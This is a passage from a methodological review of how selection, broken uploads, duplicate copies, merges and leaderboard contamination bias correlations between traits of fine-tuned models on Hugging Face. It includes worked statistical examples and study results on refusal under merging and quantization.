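Many uploads never produce a score. Of the 1,600 fully trained fine-tunes that Kahana and colleagues set out to test, 1,208 ran. The others had missing weights, were too old for current software or failed for similar reasons. Mistral 7B, the oldest of the four base models, lost the most fine-tunes, with only 240 of 400 running. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) reports a survey, based mainly on the 500 most downloaded text-generation repositories, in which 256 of 313 candidates were readable. The rest had restricted access, an unsuitable file format or very large embedding tables. Old and large models are therefore more likely to be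 missing from a study, regardless of their popularity.

### How keeping the best creates a negative correlation

Suppose a very large number of simulated models have two unrelated traits, X and Y, such as willingness to answer and programming skill. Each trait follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Uploaders publish only the tenth of models with the highest X + Y. The correlation between X and Y among the published models takes four steps to calculate.

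1. Let S = X + Y and D = X − Y. Each has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Because X and Y are unrelated bell curves with equal variance, S and D are also unrelated.
2. Selecting on S has no effect on D, which keeps its variance of 2. The variance of S shrinks, because only values more than 1.282 standard deviations above its average remain. The survivors' average is 1.755 standard deviations. For a bell curve cut in this way, the remaining share of the variance is v = 1 − 1.755 × (1.755 − 1.282) = 0.169. The variance of S is now 2 × 0.169 = 0.338.
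3. Since X = (S + D)/2 and Y = (S − D)/2, each trait now has a variance of (0.338 + 2)/4 = 0.585. Their covariance, which measures how they vary together, is (0.338 − 2)/4 = −0.415.
4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, so r = −0.415/0.585 = −0.71.

A published model that is weak on one trait must be very strong on the other, or it would not have made the top tenth. Statisticians call this collider bias. A researcher who saw only the published models might conclude that training a model to be more willing makes it worse at programming, although neither trait affects the other.

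The same steps give r = (v − 1)/(v + 1) for any cut-off on the sum. The bias is smaller when uploaders are less selective:

| Share of models kept | Remaining share of the variance of S | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.17 | −0.71 |
| Top 50% | 0.36 | −0.47 |
| Top 80% | 0.58 | −0.26 |
| Top 99.8% | 0.98 | −0.01 |

The last row matches the 0.2% of repositories that became unreachable in the versioning study. Even if those had been the models with the lowest totals, losing them would hardly have changed the correlation. Uploaders' choices about what not to publish could bias the sample much more than deletion at that rate.

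Researchers can introduce the same bias themselves. Kahana and colleagues developed a fast search that asks every model a few questions, then asks the best 100 more questions. With an average of 50 questions per model, it usually finds one of the top few models in a tree. It works well for choosing a model, but correlations among those 100 would be distorted because the search selected them by total score. Leaderboards can have a similar effect when uploaders publish only models that rank well.

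### How broken models create a positive correlation

Now suppose that uploaders publish everything, including models damaged in training or saved incorrectly. Among the working models, X and Y are again unrelated, each with a variance of 1. Twenty per cent of the uploads are broken. On average, these score three standard deviations lower than the working models on both traits, with the same spread around their own average.

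1. The average of all models on each trait is 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6. The working models are therefore 0.6 above the overall average, and the broken ones are 2.4 below it.
2. The difference between the two groups adds 0.8 × 0.6² + 0.2 × 2.4² = 0.288 + 1.152 = 1.44 to the variance of each trait. The total variance is 1 + 1.44 = 2.44.
3. Within each group the traits are unrelated, so the covariance comes only from the difference between groups. Both traits differ by the same amount in the same direction, so this is also 1.44.
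4. The correlation is 1.44/2.44 = 0.59.

In this case the correlation shows only that some models are broken. The 20% and the three standard deviations are assumptions, since nobody has published an estimate of how many language models on the hub are broken.

For dispositions, the direction of the bias depends on how the test scores nonsense. A broken model that answers every harmful request with gibberish would look safe on a test that counts any answer without harmful content as safe, but it would fail a mathematics test. If such models scored three standard deviations higher on safety and three lower on mathematics, the covariance would be −1.44 and the correlation −0.59. The researcher might then report a trade-off between safety and skill that doesn't exist among working models.

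A real sample can contain both selected and broken models, and the two biases may partly cancel. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't prove that the sample is unbiased.

### Random sampling within trees

The simplest remedy for popularity bias is to draw models at random. Wu and colleagues' crawl shows that researchers can get a complete list of public repositories to draw from. Sampling separately within each tree prevents one large family from supplying most of the models and lets researchers compare correlations across trees.

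Random sampling picks up extreme models only in proportion to how common they are, so a random sample of 100 models from a large tree has a 37% chance of containing none of its top 1% (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). Many of the sampled models will have hardly any users. Random sampling suits a study of what fine-tuning does to traits, but a study of what users encounter should give more weight to models with many downloads.

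Some of the chosen models will fail to run. Replacing them with working models would reintroduce selection bias, so the researcher should report how many failed and from which trees, and try to repair those with simple faults.

### Screening out broken models

Researchers should choose a rule for screening out broken models before they see any correlations. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a model broken because it doesn't fit the pattern. The rule also shouldn't depend on the traits under study. For example, it could require that a model loads, answers a few neutral prompts in readable sentences and stops at a sensible point.

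No screening rule will catch every broken model, and a few are enough to distort the correlation. If screening removed nine-tenths of the broken models in the example above, their share of the sample would fall from 20% to 2.4%, but the correlation would still be 0.18.

A rule that uses the scores can do the opposite. If every model worked and a researcher discarded the bottom fifth by total score, the correlation between two unrelated traits would be −0.26, as in the table above. Publishing the results with and without screening would let readers see how much they depend on the rule.

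### Weighting

Kahana and colleagues' mixture of popular and random models can represent a whole tree if each model is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. For example, a sample from an invented tree of 4,000 fine-tunes might include the 300 most popular and 100 chosen at random from the other 3,700. The popular models were certain to be included, so each has a weight of 1. Each randomly chosen model represents 37 models, so it has a weight of 37.

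The cost is precision, because the results now depend mostly on the 100 random models. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

n_eff = (300 × 1 + 100 × 37)² / (300 × 1² + 100 × 37²) = 4,000² / 137,200 ≈ 117

The 400 tested models therefore provide about as much information on the whole tree as 117 models drawn at random would, before adjusting for shared ancestry. Weighting also requires every model to have had some chance of selection. It can account for models that their makers deleted or never uploaded only if similar models are in the sample and the researcher can estimate how many are missing.

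### Repeated snapshots

A researcher who lists the hub's models every month can see which ones disappear and whether they had anything in common. *On the Suitability of Hugging Face Hub for Empirical Studies*, by Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, recommends sharing a study's data or using an outside source such as HFCommunity, which publishes periodic copies of the hub's records, because the platform changes quickly. Laufer and colleagues have published their census data, so anyone could check how many of the models in it are still online.

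Lists of names and labels show that a model is gone, but not how it behaved. To record that, researchers have to test models soon after they appear and keep the scores of those that later vanish. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that closed in 2025, did something similar. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), its results were public and permanent to discourage selective reporting, although uploaders still chose which models to submit.

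A researcher with scores from before the deletions could compare the models that disappeared with those that stayed and recalculate the correlation with both included. Monthly snapshots would miss any model uploaded and deleted between two of them. They also cannot distinguish a deleted model from one made private, and they omit training runs that never reached the hub. To study those runs, a researcher would have to get discarded versions from uploaders or train a set of fine-tunes and keep every one.

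## Should merges and quantized copies be counted?

A random sample of the hub would include many models made without training, by averaging existing weights (merges) or rounding them (quantized copies). Each one is therefore closely tied to other models that may be in the same sample. A quantized copy should not normally count as a separate model in a correlation between traits, but merges are a harder case.

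### Averaging and rounding

People usually merge models that descend from the same base model, because their parameters then correspond one to one. The simplest merge of models A and B is a weighted average:

θ_merge = λ·θ_A + (1 − λ)·θ_B

Here θ is all of a model's parameters and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to A. If a parameter is 0.20 in A and 0.60 in B, an equal merge sets it to 0.40, and a merge with λ = 0.75 sets it to 0.30. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) applies this formula to an instruct model and a reasoning model with a common ancestor. It argues that the merged model's overall error should be at most slightly higher than the worse parent's, but this doesn't determine how any particular trait changes.

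TIES, a more elaborate method, takes each parent's changes from the base model and sets the smallest ones to zero. Where the parents moved a parameter in opposite directions, it picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. It then adds the result to the base model.

Quantization rounds each parameter to one of a few allowed values. With four bits there are sixteen allowed values, which software typically spaces separately for each small group of parameters. If the parameters in one group range from −0.30 to 0.45, the allowed values are −0.30, −0.25, −0.20 and so on up to 0.45, and a parameter of 0.13 becomes 0.15. With eight bits there are 256 allowed values about 0.003 apart, and the same parameter becomes 0.129. Some methods, including the popular AWQ and GPTQ, also run sample text through the model to help choose the rounded values.

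### How common are copies?

The 10a Labs census of models with their safety training removed counted 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies (67% of the total) and 547 merges (4%). Three accounts produced 52% of the copies. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or nine each, compared with an average of 2.4. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), an earlier count, covered 8,608 similar repositories. More than half used GGUF, a file format designed for running models on consumer hardware.

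Comparable figures for the whole hub are scarce. One of the three accounts in the census hosts more than 26,000 models of all kinds, about 0.8% of everything Hugging Face listed in autumn 2026. *Economies of Open Intelligence* measured downloads instead of uploads, and found that 21% went to fine-tunes, 16% to models with further pretraining and only 4% to quantized copies. Sokhansanj likewise found that versions at 16 bits or more were the most downloaded. Quantized copies are therefore likely to be a bigger problem in a random sample of uploads than in a sample weighted by downloads.

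### What copies do to a correlation

Suppose there are 100 original fine-tunes, and other people have copied ten of them 24 times each. The hub then holds 340 repositories. If the copies behave exactly like their originals, treating every repository as a separate model gives ten of the originals a weight of 25 and the other ninety a weight of 1. With these weights, the formula from the previous section gives the effective sample size:

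n_eff = (90 × 1 + 10 × 25)² / (90 × 1² + 10 × 25²) = 340² / 6,340 ≈ 18

The 340 repositories carry about as much information as 18 equally weighted models, before allowing for shared ancestry. Deleting the copies would leave 100 models. If two traits were unrelated, 95% of samples of 100 independent models would give a correlation between −0.20 and 0.20. With 18 models, the range would be −0.47 to 0.47. A researcher who assumed that all 340 were independent would expect a range of only −0.11 to 0.11, and would often mistake chance correlations for real ones.

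The copies can also change the correlation, because 74% of the repositories now represent ten models that people chose to copy. If those ten are unusual, for instance because they are both skilled and uncensored, the correlation mostly reflects them.

By the same formula, the census's 11,635 originals and copies are equivalent to at most about 2,760 equally weighted models. This limit assumes that copies are spread evenly among the busiest producer's 192 originals, and evenly among all the others. Copying is probably uneven within both groups, which would make the true figure lower.

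Measuring each model's change from its parent doesn't remove the problem. A copy's parent is the model it was copied from, so its changes are close to zero on every trait. For example, fine-tuning might lower two traits by one standard deviation on average, with the changes otherwise unrelated. If half the sample consists of copies with no change, the gap between copies and fine-tunes adds 0.25 to each variance and 0.25 to the covariance. The variation among the fine-tunes adds another 0.5 to each variance, so the correlation is 0.25/0.75 = 0.33, solely because the fine-tunes changed and the copies didn't.

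Removing copies loses little of the family tree, because copies are far less likely than fine-tunes to have descendants, as Laufer and colleagues note. A sensible rule is to keep one version of each set of weights, normally the most precise. If the original has disappeared from the hub, a surviving copy can replace it.

### Do traits interpolate under merging?

Merges would cause a more extreme distortion if every trait followed the same weighted average as the parameters. Suppose parent A refuses 90% of harmful requests and scores 40 in mathematics, while parent B refuses 50% and scores 70. Merges that give A a weight λ of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would refuse 60%, 70% and 80% of harmful requests and score 62.5, 55 and 47.5 in mathematics. Any number of such merges would lie on the line between the parents and add no information beyond the parents' scores, but the correlation across them would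 be exactly −1. If B had scored 20 in mathematics instead, it would be exactly 1.

Personality fits this pattern fairly closely when only one trait is involved. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to be high or low on each of five traits, such as extraversion. They subtracted the original weights from each version and added the difference back at strengths from 0.1 to 2. The strength correlated above 0.9 with the model's score on a personality questionnaire. When they added differences for all five traits at once, the average correlation was only 0.58. Interference between traits may explain some of that drop, but the second test also used only strengths from 0.1 to 0.4, and a narrower range lowers a correlation by itself.

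Safety traits can behave very differently. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) made two fine-tunes of a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, one to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm and one to refuse jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The table gives percentages for equal merges of the two and for the midpoint that interpolation would predict.

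| Model | Harm levels classified correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent trained to classify | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Parent trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Midpoint of the parents | 38.9 | 44.4 | 86.9 |
| Merge by simple average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Merge by TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |

The merged models refused nearly as often as the parent trained to refuse, but lost most of the other parent's ability to classify prompts. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weight changes, which were four to five times larger in the parent trained to refuse. That parent had also seen about 29 times as many examples. When they retrained it on the same number of examples as the other parent, the simple average of the two refused 58.8% of jailbreaks, closer to the midpoint between the parents, but still classified only 10.5%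 of prompts correctly. With a method that randomly discards some of the weight changes before applying TIES, refusal fell from 85.3% to 29.2% after the retraining.

The classification scores need some caution because guessing among four levels should give about 25%, so a score near zero suggests that a model wasn't answering in the required form. The experiment also involves only one small model and one pair of skills. Still, refusal ended up far from the midpoint, and the merging method alone made a large difference.

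Results on reasoning are mixed. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) reports that most reasoning habits change smoothly as the weighting shifts from one parent model to the other, though on one benchmark several habits crossed over when the parents' weights were nearly equal. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) merged Qwen3 models that answer directly with versions that reason at length. Accuracy and answer length generally rose with the reasoning model's weight, but not linearly, and some merges were more accurate than the reasoning parent while giving shorter answers.

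A merge can fall outside its parents' range on safety as well. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes a method that merges only selected layers of a fine-tune with a safer model. When the fine-tune was a Llama 3.1 model trained on school mathematics, the merged model scored 78.5%, higher than the fine-tune, and gave fewer harmful answers than the original instruct model.

Merges are therefore not always redundant, but many merges of one pair of parents are still a poor basis for a correlation. Even if the traits follow a curve between the parents instead of a straight line, the parents fix both ends of the curve. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, any series of merges running from one parent to the other would tend to show more refusal with less classification, because the parents differ that way.

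### How quantization changes refusal, truthfulness and ability

A quantized copy has had no new training, so any measured difference from the original comes from rounding and measurement noise. If rounding has little effect, comparing the copy with the original is an easy way to measure the noise. Several recent studies suggest that rounding often has little effect at eight bits, but less reliably so at four.

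*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three chat models with three or four billion parameters. In one test, the models had to continue a harmful answer whose first few words were already written. Running the same weights twice gave identical text, but using an 8-bit copy changed whether the answer was judged harmful on 10%, 10% and 3% of the 562 requests. The overall rate of harmful answers moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, which is about what chance would produce. If 10% of 562 verdicts change and each is equally likely to go either way, the rate typically moves by √56/562, or 1.3 points.

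At four bits, two of the models changed by more than that. Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful answers 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. In a second test, with jailbreak prompts and no prepared opening, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Kaya also altered the original weights by random amounts of the same size as the rounding errors. Across six versions of each model, the average change was only 0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. Reversing the sign of the actual rounding errors shifted both models in the opposite direction, though neither reversal was significant by itself. The shifts thus seem to depend on the particular rounding errors, so another 4-bit copy of the same model can behave differently. Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, shifted neither model.

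Kaya also tested harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. The table shows each 4-bit copy's change from the original in percentage points.

| Model | Jailbreaks complied with | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | −8.6 |

In the two models with sizeable changes, refusal of harmful and harmless requests moved in the same direction. These copies had no further training, so the cause cannot be training data that affected both. They are therefore rare evidence that the two kinds of refusal are linked inside the model, or at least that both depend on how much a prompt looks like a jailbreak. The evidence is thin, because Llama's fall in compliance is the only change in the table that Kaya confirmed in a planned test, and Llama's refusal of ordinary safe requests barely changed.

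Larger collections of models show how much the result depends on the model and the format. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared eight models with fewer than two billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits. After correcting automatic labels with human ones, it estimated that the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points in 4-bit copies, compared with 4.7 points when measured with a keyword detector. Average over-refusal hardly changed, but it rose by 22.4 points in one small Qwen model and fell by 15.2 in another.

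*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found much larger losses. In ten of the 51 combinations it tested, which covered six models in various formats, refusal fell by 11 to 68 points while the similarity of the model's answers to reference texts held steady, rose or fell by about two points. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ. Q4_K_M copies changed refusal by less than three points, which agrees with Kaya's result. But Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B lost 22.7 points of refusal, while Kaya's showed no clear change. The two studies used different prompts and builds, and either difference could explain the gap.

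In Kadadekar's data, quantized copies with better answers refused more within three of the six models and less within the other three, so a single correlation over all 51 rows would not describe either group.

4-bit quantization seems to leave truthfulness mostly intact. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge simple statements as true or false. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B judged 97.2% of them correctly at 16 bits and 95.1% or 96.8% at four bits, depending on the method. One 2-bit copy scored only 68.5%. Some 4-bit copies also lost more accuracy. For example, an AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B scored 73.7% on statements joined by "and", down from 91.8% before quantization.

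The scoring method can matter more than the quantization. Abbas and colleagues used one test of whether models prefer a correct answer to a false one. The 4-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B improved by 9.8 points when they scored each answer separately, but worsened by 13.6 points when the model chose between lettered options. Quantization had changed the model's preference for the first or second position. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, they found no significant change in any model with separate scoring, but ten significant changes with lettered scoring.

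### Using copies to measure noise

For most text, rounding does not push a model in any consistent direction. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. Where a model was nearly undecided between two next words, alteration pushed it towards the runner-up about half the time (50.4%). Felicio also treated the 54 pairings of a model with a set of texts, rather than the 802 copies, as the independent units.

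A researcher could therefore test an 8-bit copy of each original alongside the fine-tunes. If the copies' changes from their originals have variance V_c on some trait, and the fine-tunes' changes from their parents have variance V_f, the share of the fine-tunes' variance that is not noise is roughly

1 − V_c/V_f

If a trait's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points among fine-tunes and 3 among copies of the same model, the share of variance not due to noise is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. Noise weakens correlations, and the usual correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two traits' shares. If both shares are 0.64, an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.30/0.64 = 0.47.

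The correction assumes that errors on the two traits are unrelated, and the copies can also be used to check this. If the copies' changes in refusal and toxicity correlate, part of the correlation among fine-tunes may come from how the traits are measured. For example, the same judge may score the same kinds of answer wrongly on both traits.

The estimate of noise can be wrong in either direction. Copies include the effect of rounding, which makes V_c too large. But Fraser and colleagues found that repeated tests of one model generally varied more after fine-tuning, so a copy of an instruct model may understate the noise in its fine-tunes. Even 8-bit rounding can change a model's behavior. In Abbas and colleagues' study, the 8-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B refused harmful requests about 10 percentage points more often than the original. Their 8-bit method also rounds the model's activations, and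 changing which questions the model processed together altered up to 6.4% of its answers. Copies should come from many originals, and the researcher should test them under the same conditions as the fine-tunes.

Copies can also be broken. Kaya excluded a GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B because the conversion had ruined it. One such copy could inflate V_c enough to make real differences among fine-tunes look like noise.

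### Making use of merges

A merge's recipe consists of its parents, the merge method and the weight given to each parent. If the model card gives all three, another person can usually rebuild the model without any training data, which is impossible for most fine-tunes. The parents' training data may still be unknown, but merging adds no new unknown data.

When a merge's parents are available, a researcher can test all three models and calculate how far the merge departs from interpolation:

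departure = merge's score − [λ × A's score + (1 − λ) × B's score]

For the simple average in Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, the departures from the predicted scores are −26.2 points for classification, +36.7 for refusing jailbreaks and −5.9 for answering harmless prompts. Subtracting the predicted scores removes the straight-line trend that would otherwise make the traits correlate. If two traits departed from their predicted scores together across merges of many different parents, that would be more informative than a correlation between their raw scores, but it wouldn't prove a link inside the model, since one parent's larger changes can move several traits towards that parent's scores at once.

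Merges from the same parents would still need to count as one group, and merges that share only one parent partly overlap. Methods that require a strict tree cannot include merges, and Laufer and colleagues left them out of their comparison of relatives. Multilevel regression can include them by giving each merge a share of each parent's offset, as statisticians do for pupils who attended two schools. Some uploaders try many merge recipes to climb rankings, so the published merges may be a selected few. A researcher can avoid that selection by merging randomly chosen pairs of public fine-tunes.

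## How do leaderboards shape which models exist?

Many makers of merges and fine-tunes hoped to climb the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran from 2023 until March 2025. Anyone could submit an open-weight model, and the company tested it on spare capacity in its own computing cluster. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* puts the total at over 11,000 models. Uploaders knew which tests counted and could choose their training data, merges and submissions to score well on them. Correlations in the scores therefore partly reflect this competition.

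### Two versions of the leaderboard

The first version of the leaderboard began with four multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest next step in a series of actions) and TruthfulQA (questions built around common misconceptions). TruthfulQA was the closest the leaderboard came to measuring a disposition. *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (clefourrier, 2023) announced the retesting of more than 2,000 models and the addition of three tests: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), WinoGrande (deciding which of two words fits a gap) and DROP (questions that require both reading and arithmetic).

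The DROP test stayed on Hugging Face's leaderboard for only a few weeks. *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a Hugging Face post about the failure, reports that most models scored below 10 out of 100. The testing software stopped each answer at the first full stop, which turned 12.25 into 12. It also let good models continue past a correct answer and invent another question, then marked the whole text as wrong. When staff cut the answers at the first line break instead, DROP scores correlated well with scores on the other tests, a correlation the original scoring had hidden.

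MMLU had a similar problem early on. In Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, staff scored the same questions in three ways. Llama 65B beat Falcon 40B under one method (63.7% to 57.1%) but lost under the leaderboard's own (48.8% to 52.7%). Combining scores from different sources in one correlation is therefore risky, even when the test has the same name.

In June 2024 the company replaced all six remaining tests. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons: the old tests had become too easy, some contained errors, and some models had probably trained on the questions. The replacements were:

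- IFEval: following exact instructions about format
- BBH: the BIG-bench Hard reasoning tasks
- MATH Level 5: the hardest problems from school mathematics competitions
- GPQA: science questions at PhD level
- MuSR: long puzzles such as murder mysteries
- MMLU-Pro: a harder MMLU with ten options per question

TruthfulQA had no successor, so the second version says nothing about honesty.

The published counts for the first version differ slightly. The post about the second version gives both 7,400 and 7,500 models, while the results table in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* has about 7,260 rows. The second version's table has about 4,580 rows, bringing the combined count to roughly 11,840, which fits the company's total.

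*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) dates the leaderboard's retirement to 13 March 2025. On 14 March, burtenshaw posted that it was retired and recommended several specialised rankings instead. One commenter complained that independent developers now had nowhere to compete.

### Training on data that resemble the tests

Contamination is training on a test's questions or close copies of them. It can happen by accident because fine-tuning datasets often combine text from many sources. Hugging Face's staff found that some instruction datasets included material from both GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Models trained on such datasets would score higher on both tests, which would create a positive correlation between apparent truthfulness and apparent skill at mathematics.

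Suppose honesty and mathematics scores are otherwise unrelated, and 30% of fine-tunes used a dataset that raised both by 1.5 standard deviations. By the same calculation as for broken uploads, the correlation would be 0.32. This is a case of bundled data, except that the models may have learned only the test answers, without becoming more honest or better at mathematics.

The longest dispute was about TruthfulQA. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, natolambert warned that UltraFeedback, a dataset for training models on preferred answers, contained the test's prompts. A staff member asked for a list of affected models and later closed the thread because nobody had replied. HDiffusion's *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* then listed ten models, traced from the top 20, that had used UltraFeedback or a similar dataset called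 Nectar, or that descended from models that had. Two of the ten turned out to descend from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback.

A staff member ran a contamination test that supported the complaint, and the team began hiding flagged models by default. Testing the whole leaderboard would have taken too much computing, because the team hadn't saved the word probabilities that the test needs. The flags therefore cover only what volunteers reported, and an unflagged model may still be contaminated.

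Contamination with one test can also change scores on others. The model card *UDKai_Garrulus* describes a fine-tune that its maker deliberately contaminated with slightly modified WinoGrande questions, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. According to the card, Garrulus also improved on TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and ARC, and was the first model with seven billion parameters to average over 75% on the leaderboard. *udkai_Turdus* (Hromada, 2024) gives before-and-after scores for a sister model trained with one pass through the data instead of two.

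| Test | Parent | Turdus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 71.42 | 73.38 | +1.96 |
| HellaSwag | 87.59 | 88.56 | +0.97 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.64 | 67.11 | +1.47 |
| MMLU | 64.84 | 64.52 | −0.32 |
| GSM8K | 70.74 | 67.70 | −3.04 |
| Average of the five | 72.05 | 72.25 | +0.21 |

If many uploaders copied this recipe, TruthfulQA would correlate positively with common-sense reasoning and negatively with mathematics, even if honesty and arithmetic didn't conflict. One possible explanation is that preference training sharpens a model's choice between given answers, which helps on multiple-choice tests but not on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution. MMLU doesn't fit this explanation, because it is also multiple-choice and scores on it didn't improve.

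The evidence comes from one training run. Stanford AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC* lists 817 questions. If each answer is scored right or wrong, a score near 66% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The gain of 1.47 points is smaller than that, though comparing two models on the same questions is usually more precise. The parent model's own ancestry was also under suspicion, so its TruthfulQA score may already have been too high.

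Even without contamination, it's unclear what a high TruthfulQA score means. In the forum thread *Reasoning behind including TruthfulQA?*, a user argued that the test encourages developers to make models that stubbornly deny things, even true ones, such as an actress's appearance in a particular film. If that is right, fine-tunes that have learned to deny or decline more would look more honest, and TruthfulQA would correlate with over-refusal. Nobody seems to have tested this. The reasoning account that Burnell and colleagues proposed could also explain high scores, so a correlation with TruthfulQA could reflect ability, caution, leaked questions or honesty.

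Changing a leaderboard's tests provides a partial check on contamination. When staff compared the two versions of the leaderboard, they found that some models scored high on GSM8K but close to zero on MATH Level 5. Those models may have been trained for the old test without becoming good at mathematics, though MATH's strict answer format could also have lowered their scores. Other models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored 0 on GSM8K because of a formatting fault but did decently on MATH. Researchers can run a similar check with tests that nobody was competing on when the models were released.

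### Merging models that already rank high

Merging spread contamination to models whose makers had never used the contaminated data. One user in HDiffusion's thread said that people merged the highest-scoring models to get a slightly higher score, then merged the results again. Some entries combined eight or more models. Hugging Face later described top-ranked models that had gone through more than 20 successive steps of merging or fine-tuning.

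rishiraj's *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* follows one suspected source, Marcoroni-7B-v3. Its ancestry included a model that shared a dataset with a flagged one, but staff never flagged Marcoroni itself. People merged it widely before it disappeared from the hub, and its descendants stayed on the leaderboard. A commenter traced it through several steps to Beagle14-7B, whose maker, mlabonne, agreed that all these models should carry a flag and expressed embarrassment at having spread them unknowingly. Another commenter found Marcoroni very suspicious but urged people to be careful about making accusations.

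The case of Turdus and Garrulus is clearer because their maker had disclosed the contamination. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, reported that every seven-billion-parameter model then ranked above mlabonne's NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. Most of the examples were merges that used Turdus or Garrulus, and staff flagged the models on the list.

Merging top-scoring models would create positive correlations among the leaderboard's tests, because the merges inherit their parents' inflated scores together. It can also link rank with traits that no test measured. If the most merged parent were unusually flattering, many flattering models would appear near the top, and flattery would correlate with the average score. That correlation would come entirely from one model, however many merges a researcher counted. Biologists call a similar effect in genetics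 hitchhiking, where a gene spreads because it sits close to a useful one.

If a merge's parents are known, comparing it with them would cancel out most of what it inherited. The leaderboard's staff began to require a model card and a licence, but wrote that they had no good way to make people disclose parents or training data. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* advises comparing merges only with other merges, because merges tend to score higher than they actually perform. The second version of the leaderboard highlighted a hand-picked list of models and let users vote on which submissions to test first.

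A contaminated model can still be good. Two users in HDiffusion's thread preferred a flagged model to its rivals for role-play and humour. Excluding every flagged model from a study might therefore remove an unusual kind of model as well as some false scores.

### Submitting only the variants that raise the average

An uploader who trains several variants and submits the one with the best average score is selecting on the sum of the scores. This lowers the correlations between tests, as it did for the published models simulated earlier. The effect is smaller when more tests are summed. Keeping the top tenth by the sum of two unrelated traits gave a correlation of −0.71, but the same calculation with six unrelated tests gives −0.16 for each pair.

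Turdus's scores show how an average can make such a trade-off look attractive. Hromada defended the model against flagging partly because its average on the five tests other than WinoGrande had risen slightly, but that gain combined a 3-point loss in mathematics with improvements on other tests. An uploader who kept only the variants with higher averages would publish many models with this kind of trade-off.

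It is hard to establish how often uploaders tested variants privately and submitted only some of them. Hugging Face reported that users sometimes submitted many variants at once, which shows that they made families of near-copies. But the unsubmitted variants left no trace, and no published count of them seems to exist for this leaderboard.

How the average is calculated also matters. In the second version, staff rescaled each test so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100. This stretches the differences between models on multiple-choice tests, which gives those tests more weight in the average. Rescaling a finished set of scores this way hardly affects the correlation between two tests, but it changes which variants uploaders have reason to submit next.

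### Practising for the test without seeing it

An uploader can give a model an advantage on GSM8K over equally able models by training it on thousands of other school mathematics problems. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) called this "training on the test task" and argued that it distorts comparisons between models, especially between old and new ones, because newer models have usually had more of this training. They proposed fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it. *Train-before-test harmonizes language model rankings*, a 2025 follow-up, found that rankings from different tests agree more closely after this step.

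Uneven practice can weaken the correlation between two tests if some uploaders train their models for one and some for the other, or strengthen it if the same uploaders train for both. In a study of skills, giving every fine-tune the same practice removes either distortion. This would not suit a study of dispositions, because the same refusal training would erase much of the difference in refusal that the researcher wanted to measure.

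Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of test-specific gains in another way. They compared 90 models on two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2025. Every model came out after MATH-500, but only some came out after the AIME questions appeared in February 2025. Their regression was

logit(AIME) = α + β · logit(MATH-500) + γ · (1 if released after AIME, otherwise 0)

The logit of a score p is log[p/(1 − p)], which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. If later models had trained on the AIME questions, they would do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict, and γ should be positive. The estimate was positive but not statistically significant (p-value = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence of inflation, though a modest amount remains possible.

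### Which limits stayed stable?

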